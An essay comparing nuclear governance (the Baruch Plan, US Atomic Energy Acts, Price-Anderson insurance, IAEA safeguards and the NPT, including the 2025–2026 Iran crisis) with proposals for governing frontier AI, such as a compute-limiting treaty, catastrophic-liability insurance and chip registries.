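Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think clearer policy and better negotiators would probably not have saved the plan, and that agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power on both sides, far more fear of an arms race, or perhaps Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945. This seems right, and it means reformers should not take Baruch's blunders as the main lesson, though admirers of the Acheson-Lilienthal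 Report are tempted to.

They also warn against learning only from the outcome. This is a single case, and one large shock could have changed the result, so they recommend studying how people formed their beliefs and made decisions. Senior American officials spent months drafting plans to give up a powerful technology, and one of those plans became official policy. Someone who looked only at the vote could miss this and might conclude that no leading state will ever consider such a step.

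Zaidi and Dafoe's first lesson is that radical plans can get this far when a technology is spectacular and people feel that ordinary politics has failed them. Such support may not last. Baruch's team backed international control only as long as the United States did not have to compromise much. Technical experts can shape a plan, but they also need political skill. Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas in this plan but had little further influence on policy in 1946, partly because he had made a poor impression on Truman at their first private meeting.

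### A treaty to stop superintelligence

For AI, the closest equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority would be a joint international project that alone could build the most powerful systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI consider such a project in their 2026 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but prefer a halt. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and argue that nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to make it safe.

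The proposed agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would bring in or put pressure on other countries. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would cover new runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but people could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) or their equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

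The 16-chip limit works like the "red light" of 1946. A large unregistered cluster would be illegal whatever its owner used it for, and small ones would not matter much. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, though they would pass 10²² in about two weeks.

Inside the monitored facilities, the draft depends on the kind of inspection the 1946 consultants distrusted. Countries and companies would keep their chips, and inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to make this check eventually. Until those exist, inspectors would need continuous physical access.

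They respond to the transition problem by proposing to build the agreement in stages. Governments would begin with transparency and confidence-building, then take more demanding steps as political support grew. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might expose sensitive information on both sides.

Starting with transparency has the drawback Wallace saw in Baruch's plan. China would have to say where its data centres were, and perhaps reveal its smuggled chips, while American companies still had far more computing power. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States would be ahead and better informed. But the imbalance is smaller than in 1946. Both countries already build advanced AI, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. Zaidi and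 Dafoe also think rough equality is one of the conditions that might have made an atomic agreement possible.

If the leader has only a small lead and stops, a rival that secretly continues can be ahead within a year. A country that openly withdrew from the agreement could also move quickly, because the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying existing chips and the means of making more might give the world a decade or more of warning. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still use today's AI, and they rely on verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement.

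The ban on research would be the hardest part to verify. The draft needs one because better methods cut the computing power required for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. Sixteen H100s, which inspectors would have no right to check, could then train it in six days.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances general AI, and check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. The 1946 consultants would have objected that the inspectors' knowledge would fall behind. They wanted their proposed Authority to do the dangerous research itself so that it would recognise a new route to a bomb. Under the AI agreement, inspectors would check medium-sized training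 runs against approved methods, but a hidden group with a new method might not need a run large enough for them to check.

Critics can also object that tracking chips and researchers would give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the present course is worse, since it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal authority and multilateral oversight. These safeguards would be easier to enforce in a country with independent courts.

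They concede that neither government is ready to sign, but expect this to change if leaders come to see a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as real. The events of 1946 are discouraging, because leaders who had seen what one bomb did to a city still wanted more. But those leaders believed they could control their own bombs. If both governments came to believe that superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, neither would gain by cheating, and the order of the steps would matter much less. If either thought it could control such a system, it would have much the same reason to cheat that Stalin had.

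## How well did laws written before nuclear power stations serve once they were built?

While the United Nations was discussing Baruch's plan, the United States applied its central idea at home. On 1 August 1946 President Truman signed an Atomic Energy Act that made a single public body, the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the owner of the country's bomb material and the plants that made it. The AEC had five civilian members, and its first chairman was Lilienthal, who had chaired the consultants on international control. No country had a nuclear power station yet, and Congress was thinking mainly about weapons.

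### Secrecy and the break with Britain

The Act barred companies from owning fissionable material or reactors. It also created "restricted data", which covered information about atomic weapons, the production of bomb material and the use of that material for power. Such information was secret from its creation, without any official having to classify it, so in principle even an engineer's idea at home for a better reactor was a government secret. Mazuzan and Walker (1984) point out in *Controlling the Atom* that some of the strongest supporters of this government monopoly were conservative politicians who had spent their careers fighting big government.

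The Act also ended most cooperation with Britain. At Hyde Park in 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that their countries would keep working together after the war, for military and commercial purposes. Few people in Congress knew about the agreement. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's main sponsor, later told Churchill that there would have been no such Act if he had seen it. In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb, and the two countries did not resume full cooperation until 1958. The Act probably slowed Britain down, but it also cut the United States off from a capable partner, and by the early 1950s American officials were worrying about Britain's progress with civilian reactors.

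That worry helped to end the monopoly. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), the United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but its leaders feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop it first and win influence over countries short of power. They also wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses, as Eisenhower had promised in his Atoms for Peace speech. A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, let private companies build and own reactors under licence and gave them access to much of the technical data, but the government kept ownership of the fuel.

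The 1946 Act was poorly suited to civilian nuclear power, but Congress replaced it after only eight years. Replacing it was easy because no treaty partner had to agree and no company had yet invested in the old arrangement.

### One agency, two duties

The 1954 Act told the AEC to encourage nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards, while continuing to make weapons. The agency's general manager told the commissioners in 1955 that the aim was "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible". The rules were also light because nobody knew which kind of reactor would work best. The staff instead judged each design separately. A company could get a construction permit while some safety questions were still open, but had to answer them before it could get a licence to operate. This gave everyone time to learn, but it led to the Collingridge dilemma, because by the second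 decision the company had already spent its money and a refusal was much harder.

The first serious dispute came in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes at least as much fissionable material as it uses. The reactor would be about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo and cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. They refused to show the experts' report to the governor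 of Michigan.

Members of Congress were furious, and the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, considered splitting the agency. They decided against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would have struggled to recruit qualified people. Congress instead required the AEC to hold public hearings on reactor applications and publish the experts' reports.

The complaints returned when the industry grew. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors of up to 1,000 megawatts, although nobody had operated one much larger than 200 megawatts. Engineers realised that if the core of such a large reactor melted, it might break through the containment building, the structure meant to keep radioactive material inside. Safety now depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested properly. The AEC had planned a large experiment on it but diverted money from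 this and other safety research to developing breeder reactors.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests. About 90 per cent of the emergency cooling water ran out through a broken pipe without reaching the core. The test core was 9 inches long and a real one was 144 inches, so the result proved little about power stations. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from the Joint Committee. At the time, its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder programme.

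The AEC was losing other arguments too. It said it had no authority over the warm water that power stations released into rivers. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC's reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". The next year, the AEC's plan to bury nuclear waste in a Kansas salt mine collapsed after the state's geologist and other scientists challenged the site. In 1974 Congress divided the agency, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a separate energy research agency. Critics of nuclear power had wanted an independent regulator, while Nixon, after the Arab oil embargo, wanted one that would license reactors faster.

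### Did the double duty make reactors less safe?

The Detroit permit, the diverted research money and the hidden test results are good evidence that promoting nuclear power influenced the AEC's safety decisions. It is harder to show that this made reactors more dangerous. The Detroit reactor did partly melt in 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, but its designers had added that piece as a safety measure. Walker and Wellock credit the AEC with twenty years of conscientious regulation, including requirements it imposed against the industry's wishes. They wrote as NRC historians and may be lenient toward regulators, though they do criticize the hiding of the test results.

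The worst accident at an American nuclear power station happened four years after the AEC was split. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Similar faults had occurred at other power stations, but nobody had collected the reports and passed them on. The AEC had approved the reactor's construction and the NRC had licensed it to operate, so the accident counts against both arrangements. Independence had given the NRC a better reason to look for danger, but like the AEC it expected a serious accident to start with a large broken pipe.

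The AEC's double duty most clearly damaged public trust. After hearing a radiation expert from a government-funded laboratory debate one of the AEC's critics, a student said, "we can't believe him. He works for the government." By then, even accurate statements did little to help the AEC.

### Insuring an accident nobody had seen

In 1954 Francis McCune of General Electric, which built reactors, told Congress that a major accident could cost more than a company and its insurer were worth. The AEC gave ten insurance executives security clearances so they could study its records and visit its reactors. Insurers then formed pools that could offer about $60 million of cover per reactor, four times the most they had ever offered another industry.

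The AEC commissioned Brookhaven National Laboratory to study how much damage an accident could do. The study, WASH-740, assumed a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about 30 miles from a large city. In the worst case, half of the reactor's radioactive material escaped, killing up to 3,400 people, injuring up to 43,000 and causing up to $7 billion of property damage. Private insurance would have covered less than 1 per cent of the property damage.

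Brookhaven's researchers could not say how likely the accident was. A few experts gave them guesses ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, but the study said these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". If the accident cost $7 billion, a fair premium would be $70,000 a year at the highest probability and $7 at the lowest.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957, a few months before the first large American nuclear power station opened. The government would cover up to $500 million of damage after the private insurance ran out. The act capped what those involved in building or running the reactor would owe the public at the total of $560 million, though Congress could vote more money. Mazuzan and Walker found that a committee staff director picked the $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The AEC had wanted no ceiling,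 but Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, accepted the figure because he thought Congress would reject a "blank check". He settled on it in 1956, and Congress kept it after WASH-740 described an accident more than twelve times as expensive.

### Who pays now?

Under the original Act, the government's authority to sign these agreements lasted only ten years, so Congress had to revisit the arrangement. In 1966 Congress required operators to give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so that victims would not have to prove fault. In 1975 it began to replace the government's money with a pool funded by the operators.

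The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that, as of 2025, each site carries $500 million of private insurance and that, if an accident costs more, the operators of all 95 reactors in the pool must each pay a share, up to about $158 million per reactor. That adds about $15 billion, and a possible surcharge takes the total above $16 billion. The operators pay nothing into this second layer until an accident happens, and they can then pay in instalments. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) gives the limit on these as $19 million per reactor in any one year. If the pool runs out, Congress has to decide what to do, and the Price-Anderson Act does not say where the money would come from.

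Three Mile Island is the scheme's largest test so far. The insurers had $140 million available. They gave families who had left the area money for living expenses, and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The scheme worked quickly and well, but very little radioactive material had escaped. The shared pool has never had to pay, and no victim has gone without compensation because of the cap.

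The expiry date was probably the 1957 Act's best feature, because it forced Congress to correct an arbitrary figure and a one-sided bargain as lawmakers learned more. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065, so the next deadline is four decades away.

### A necessary guarantee or a subsidy?

The strongest evidence that the Act made the industry possible is what companies said at the time. McCune told Congress in 1957 that without it General Electric would stop work on the Dresden power station, near Chicago. Consolidated Edison, which was building a station near New York City, said that without the Act it would finish the reactor but not load the fuel. In 1978 the US Supreme Court accepted a lower court's finding that two power stations in the Carolinas would probably not have been completed without the Act.

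These companies had an obvious interest in saying so. In 1955 Consolidated Edison had told Congress that the lack of insurance would not slow its plans. Companies kept investing after the bill failed in 1956, although Strauss said they did so because they expected it to pass the next year. The boom in orders came only in the mid-1960s, after General Electric and Westinghouse had begun selling complete power stations at a loss. The Act was probably necessary for private companies to go ahead in the 1950s, but it was far from enough to create a market.

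The government's cover was also a subsidy. Private insurers' provisional rates in 1957 included a minimum of $1,000 a year for each additional million dollars of cover on a power reactor. At that rate, $500 million of cover would have cost $500,000 a year. The government charged by the reactor's heat output, and its fee for a station the size of Dresden was roughly $20,000. The comparison overstates the subsidy somewhat, since an accident is less likely to reach the higher layers of cover, but private insurers would not sell those layers.

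Chet Holifield, a Democratic congressman who wanted the government to build reactors on isolated sites, argued that the Act would encourage companies to take undue risks. He pointed out that "hardheaded insurance companies" had refused to cover the whole danger. The usual reply is that an owner has plenty to lose anyway, but that gives the owner a strong reason to prevent a meltdown and much less reason to contain one. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, about fourteen times what the insurers paid in claims and legal costs, and the Act did not protect the owner from that. Once the core has melted, though, the owner has lost the reactor whether or not the radioactive material stays inside. A containment building mostly protects the neighbours, so capping what the owner owes them weakens the financial reason to build a good one, and in practice regulators had to require it.

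Abolishing the cap would not necessarily have helped victims, because a bankrupt utility cannot pay. Some public-interest groups supported the Act's renewal in the 1980s for this reason. Without the Act, victims could have counted on only $160 million of private insurance.

### Applying the nuclear model to AI

The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends the 1954 Act as a model for AI because it combined commercial development with a single federal regulator. Clear national rules helped companies plan. But the Act also made the regulator responsible for the industry's growth, and Congress took twenty years to remove that responsibility.

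Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, makes the most detailed case for copying Price-Anderson. He would require developers of frontier AI to insure against "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove fault, and exclusive, so victims would claim from the developer and not from its suppliers or customers. It would also be capped. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would just make them do less.

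Trout has two main reasons for making insurance compulsory. A company worth $20 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can lose only $20 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak. The companies that most underestimate the danger may also be the ones that get ahead. A premium makes companies pay for the risk in advance, at a price set by someone less optimistic. Trout also expects insurers to act partly as regulators, by modelling the risks, inspecting companies and lobbying for stricter rules. Insurers would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so none would worry that its safety research might help a competitor.

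The nuclear record gives this last argument only moderate support. Trout's best example of private oversight is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects power stations and once helped force out a utility's chief executive. The industry founded it 22 years after the Price-Anderson Act, following the Three Mile Island accident, which the insurers' inspections had not prevented. Trout acknowledges that fear of regulation and of losing public trust helped make the institute effective, and he presents insurance as an addition to regulation, not a replacement.

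Other researchers use the same precedent more cautiously. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel for frontier AI but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) considers the European version, in which private insurance pays at least €700 million first, then the national government pays at least €500 million and a group of states pays €300 million. It warns that people may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". For example, if a criminal uses an AI model and several ordinary hacking tools to shut down a hospital, the insurer and the hospital will probably disagree about whether the attack qualifies.

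Lawmakers have also considered parts of the bargain separately. Two bills were introduced in the US Senate in 2025. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under product-liability law, while the RISE Act would shield some developers from lawsuits if they published information about their models. Neither would create a fund for victims. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive.

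### What insurers can know

Reactor insurers in 1957, like AI insurers now, had almost no accident statistics. But the reactor insurers knew what they were insuring against. Physicists could calculate how much radioactive material a reactor of a given size would contain after a given number of days, and that amount limited the possible damage. Insurers set rates by a reactor's type, use, size, location and containment, all of which they could check on a visit and most of which would stay the same for decades.

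An AI model has no fixed location, and its developer may replace it within months. The damage it could do depends on who uses it and what they connect it to, which the developer may not know. Every copy may also have the same flaw, so thousands of customers could suffer losses on the same day. Reactors of one design can share a flaw too, but they would rarely all fail together.

Reactor experts understood the physics but were still unsure how often accidents would happen. In 1975 a large government study mapped the combinations of failures that could cause an accident and concluded that the risk was very small compared with fires or dam failures. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full support for the study's summary. Two months later, a sequence of small faults and human mistakes led to the accident at Three Mile Island. AI insurers should expect to be at least as wrong about how people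 will behave as the reactor experts were.

One advantage for AI insurers is that they could run a copy of the actual model through thousands of trials, if the developer allowed it. Nobody could afford to melt full-sized reactors to see what happened, so the Idaho researchers used a nine-inch core. Trials of the model would reveal faults that appear under test conditions, but not what a determined criminal might think of later.

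A shared pool would be harder to copy for AI. It works for reactors because the cost is split among dozens of them, which keeps each contribution fairly modest. If five AI developers had to cover the $200 billion that Trout mentions, each would have to promise $40 billion and raise it just after an accident that had probably frightened their investors.

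## How far have nuclear inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked?

The American laws of 1946 and 1954 governed reactors at home. By the mid-1950s the United States was also offering reactors to other countries. Almost any uranium-fuelled reactor makes some plutonium, so governments needed a way to check what customers did with their reactors after delivery.

### Atoms for Peace and India's test

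In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and bomb material to an international agency, which would store it and supply it for peaceful projects. The United States had far more of this material than the Soviet Union. Eisenhower noted in his diary that his country could give up two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve its relative position.

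The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957 but never became an important bank for nuclear material, because suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly. Its Statute gave it two tasks, to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to make sure nobody used its help for military purposes. Only a handful of countries had a nuclear power station, so most members accepted the principle of inspection when they had almost nothing to inspect. But Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, objected in 1956 that strict inspections would divide the world into atomic haves and have-nots.

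Critics charge that Atoms for Peace spread the means to build bombs, and India is their best evidence. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but nobody had the right to inspect it. A reactor of this kind makes a little under a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. CIRUS could produce 40 megawatts, so if it ran for two-thirds of the year it would make roughly 9 kg, enough for a bomb. At a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, Western scientists had explained how to extract plutonium from used fuel, and India built a plant to do it.

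On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. India called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. That description had some basis, because the American and Soviet governments had both promoted nuclear explosives for digging canals and reservoirs. Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions.

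India had set up its own atomic energy commission in 1948, five years before Eisenhower's speech, and might have built a bomb without foreign help, though probably later. The wider evidence is mixed. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2012 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons. Both findings can be right, because civilian help may tempt a government to try for a bomb, while dependence on foreign fuel and inspectors makes it harder to finish one.

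### What inspectors count

A safeguards agreement begins with a declaration. The government lists its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of every plant that holds any. Inspectors compare the design with the building, since an extra pipe could carry material past the meters. The operator then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does:

*missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

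Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras that record movements and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. When they return, they count items, weigh containers and take samples. The director general reports any problem to the IAEA's board of 35 countries, which can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

Counting works well for fuel rods, which are separate objects with serial numbers, but much less well for plutonium that flows through a plant as a liquid or powder. If a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its yearly accounts have a standard error of 1 per cent, that error is 80 kg. An inspector who accepts a false alarm in no more than one year in twenty would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft from the accounts only if the loss exceeded about 3.3 times that error, or 264 kg. More frequent stocktaking reduces the problem, but inspectors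 at such plants still depend heavily on cameras and their own presence.

The IAEA measures losses of nuclear material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235). These figures allow for some waste in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long complained that a skilled designer could build a bomb with less.

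How often the inspectors come depends on how long a government would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Time needed to make bomb parts | Inspectors aim to detect a loss within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | Up to about a year | One year |

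An alarm that came after the bomb was finished would be of little use, so the most dangerous material needs the most visits.

### What Iraq hid

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared nuclear material in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had never entered.

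One of Iraq's main methods of enriching uranium used giant electromagnets. The Manhattan Project had used it too, but the United States dropped it soon after the Second World War because it was so inefficient. The consultants of 1946 had worried that inspectors would miss new methods, but in Iraq the inspectors missed one that most experts considered obsolete. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks carrying the magnets away.

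The old system had checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct but did little to find out whether they were complete. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that countries can sign. It requires them to declare uranium mines, relevant research, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask for access at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away.

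The Protocol is voluntary, though about 140 countries now apply it. It makes a hidden plant harder to run but can't prove that none exists. Inspectors also still need a government's permission to enter. In 1992 their samples showed that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. When they asked to see two suspicious sites, the government refused.

### What the treaty's members exchanged

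The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the ones that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members that can share the technology promise to do so. A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

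The treaty avoided the question of who should disarm first, which had stalled the Baruch Plan, by giving countries unequal duties. It didn't require any government with nuclear weapons to give them up. Inspectors can check whether Sweden has diverted any plutonium, but the treaty sets no deadline for Washington and Moscow to negotiate their weapons away.

The countries without bombs had one useful protection, because the treaty would last 25 years and they could then decide whether to continue it. In 1995 they agreed to make it permanent in return for political commitments and stronger reviews every five years. By doing so, they gave up their best means of pressing the five recognized nuclear powers to disarm.

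The treaty also lets members enrich uranium under inspection. The IAEA therefore has to distinguish a lawful plant from the first stage of a weapons programme, a task the 1946 consultants wanted to avoid.

### Why are there only nine nuclear powers?

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Many others could follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five.

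Four of the eight countries on McNamara's list did build nuclear weapons or explosives, some later than he predicted. China tested in 1964, Israel probably had a weapon by the end of the 1960s, India tested in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The wider spread that he and Kennedy feared did not happen. Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

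Kennedy gave his figure while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, as a warning of what would happen if governments did nothing. Governments did a great deal besides signing the treaty, so the gap between 25 and nine doesn't measure what the treaty alone achieved.

The treaty's record looks excellent, partly because countries that didn't want a bomb had little to lose by joining. North Korea is the only country to have joined without nuclear weapons and then built them. It announced its final withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

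West Germany and Japan, the two countries on McNamara's list with the strongest industries, relied on American protection. Sweden, which had no such alliance, spent years on weapons research but gave it up in the 1960s, largely because a bomb would have taken money from its other forces. In South Korea, Park Chung-hee began seeking a bomb in the early 1970s, prompted by the same doubts about American protection that led to his heavy-industry drive. Under American pressure, which included a threat to reconsider the whole relationship, South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and soon dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Argentina and Brazil settled their nuclear rivalry in 1991 by inspecting each other, several years before either joined the treaty.

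Still, the treaty helped. A government can give up a bomb more comfortably if its neighbours do the same and let inspectors in, and foreign pressure carries more weight when a country has broken its own promise. In a 2016 statistical study, Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for differences between countries that joined and those that did not, and still found that membership made a weapons programme less likely. Alliances and American pressure probably did more than the treaty in the cases that most worried Kennedy, while the treaty helped more with the many countries that were undecided or mainly worried about a neighbour.

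The United States and the Soviet Union also both wanted to limit the number of nuclear powers. Asterisk describes a tacit partnership between them to do so, with negotiations starting in earnest in 1965.

### Iran, North Korea and the failed review of 2026

Iran's case shows that inspectors can find violations but can do little about them. They found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, and Iran did not explain them satisfactorily. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, according to a version of its latest report published in Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026, in Persian). Iran then passed a law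 suspending cooperation with the agency. In September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran declared that agreement over in November.

Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. It contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten significant quantities of 25 kg each. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* also says the material would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, and adds that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. Inspectors aim to check such material every month. By November 2026 they had been unable to keep track of it for about 18 months, according to a statement by four Western governments in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

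No inspector has seen the enrichment plant in Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

A second war began in February 2026 and hit nuclear sites again. The IAEA told its members on 13 November that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency lacks the evidence to tell, so this does not mean that Iran is building a bomb. Iran has allowed visits to its power station at Bushehr, but not to its enrichment plants.

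The last step in the procedure, reporting to the Security Council, has been slow and may achieve little. The board put it off three times before approving it on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and either can veto action in the Council (ABP Live, *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, 2026).

Iran, Russia and China say that full inspections can resume only when the attacks and threats end. Iran's nuclear chief said on 29 November that the agency cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iranian lawmakers have drafted bills to leave the treaty and are waiting for the state to decide, as TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports. The attacks do not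 remove Iran's legal duty to admit inspectors, but a government that sees foreign aircraft destroy the plants it declared has an obvious reason to declare less.

The IAEA has no inspectors in North Korea, so it monitors the country through satellite imagery and state media. In April the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, estimated the arsenal at a few dozen warheads and reported a very serious increase in production capacity, according to The Straits Times' *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*. A new enrichment building at the Yongbyon complex could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked sets of centrifuges, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). In November Grossi told the IAEA's board that North Korea had also expanded an older plant at the complex, Zwirko reports in *UN watchdog voices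 ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (2026).

U.S. allies are testing the rules in a smaller way. South Korea, for example, plans to build nuclear-powered submarines, whose fuel can go uninspected for long periods at sea. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, wants an "ironclad guarantee" that none of the fuel will go into weapons.

The treaty's members met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, for the third review in a row. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said that the United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its inspected sites. Negotiators had already removed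 any mention of North Korea's programme, as well as a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a replacement for New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February. Six months later, the members were still divided over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses, according to Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026).

The failed conference doesn't change any member's duties under the treaty. Most of the useful revisions have happened outside these conferences. The Additional Protocol came from the IAEA's board, and the export rules came from a group of supplier countries. A member leaving the treaty would be far more damaging than a third conference ending without an agreed document.

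### What would an "IAEA for AI" inspect?

In 2023, Sam Altman and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, both proposed an international agency for AI like the IAEA (Wired-Gov, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, 2023). Such an agency would need something to count, as the IAEA counts plutonium, and in most of the detailed proposals it would count chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that could stop any training run above a set amount of computing. The system's parts correspond fairly closely to those of nuclear safeguards.

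| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Proposed system for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Nuclear material and plant designs | A global registry of advanced chips |
| Account | Stocks, deliveries and removals | A record of each chip's owners, and checks on who buys computing |
| Watch between visits | Seals and cameras | Limits inside the chips on how much they compute or how they connect |
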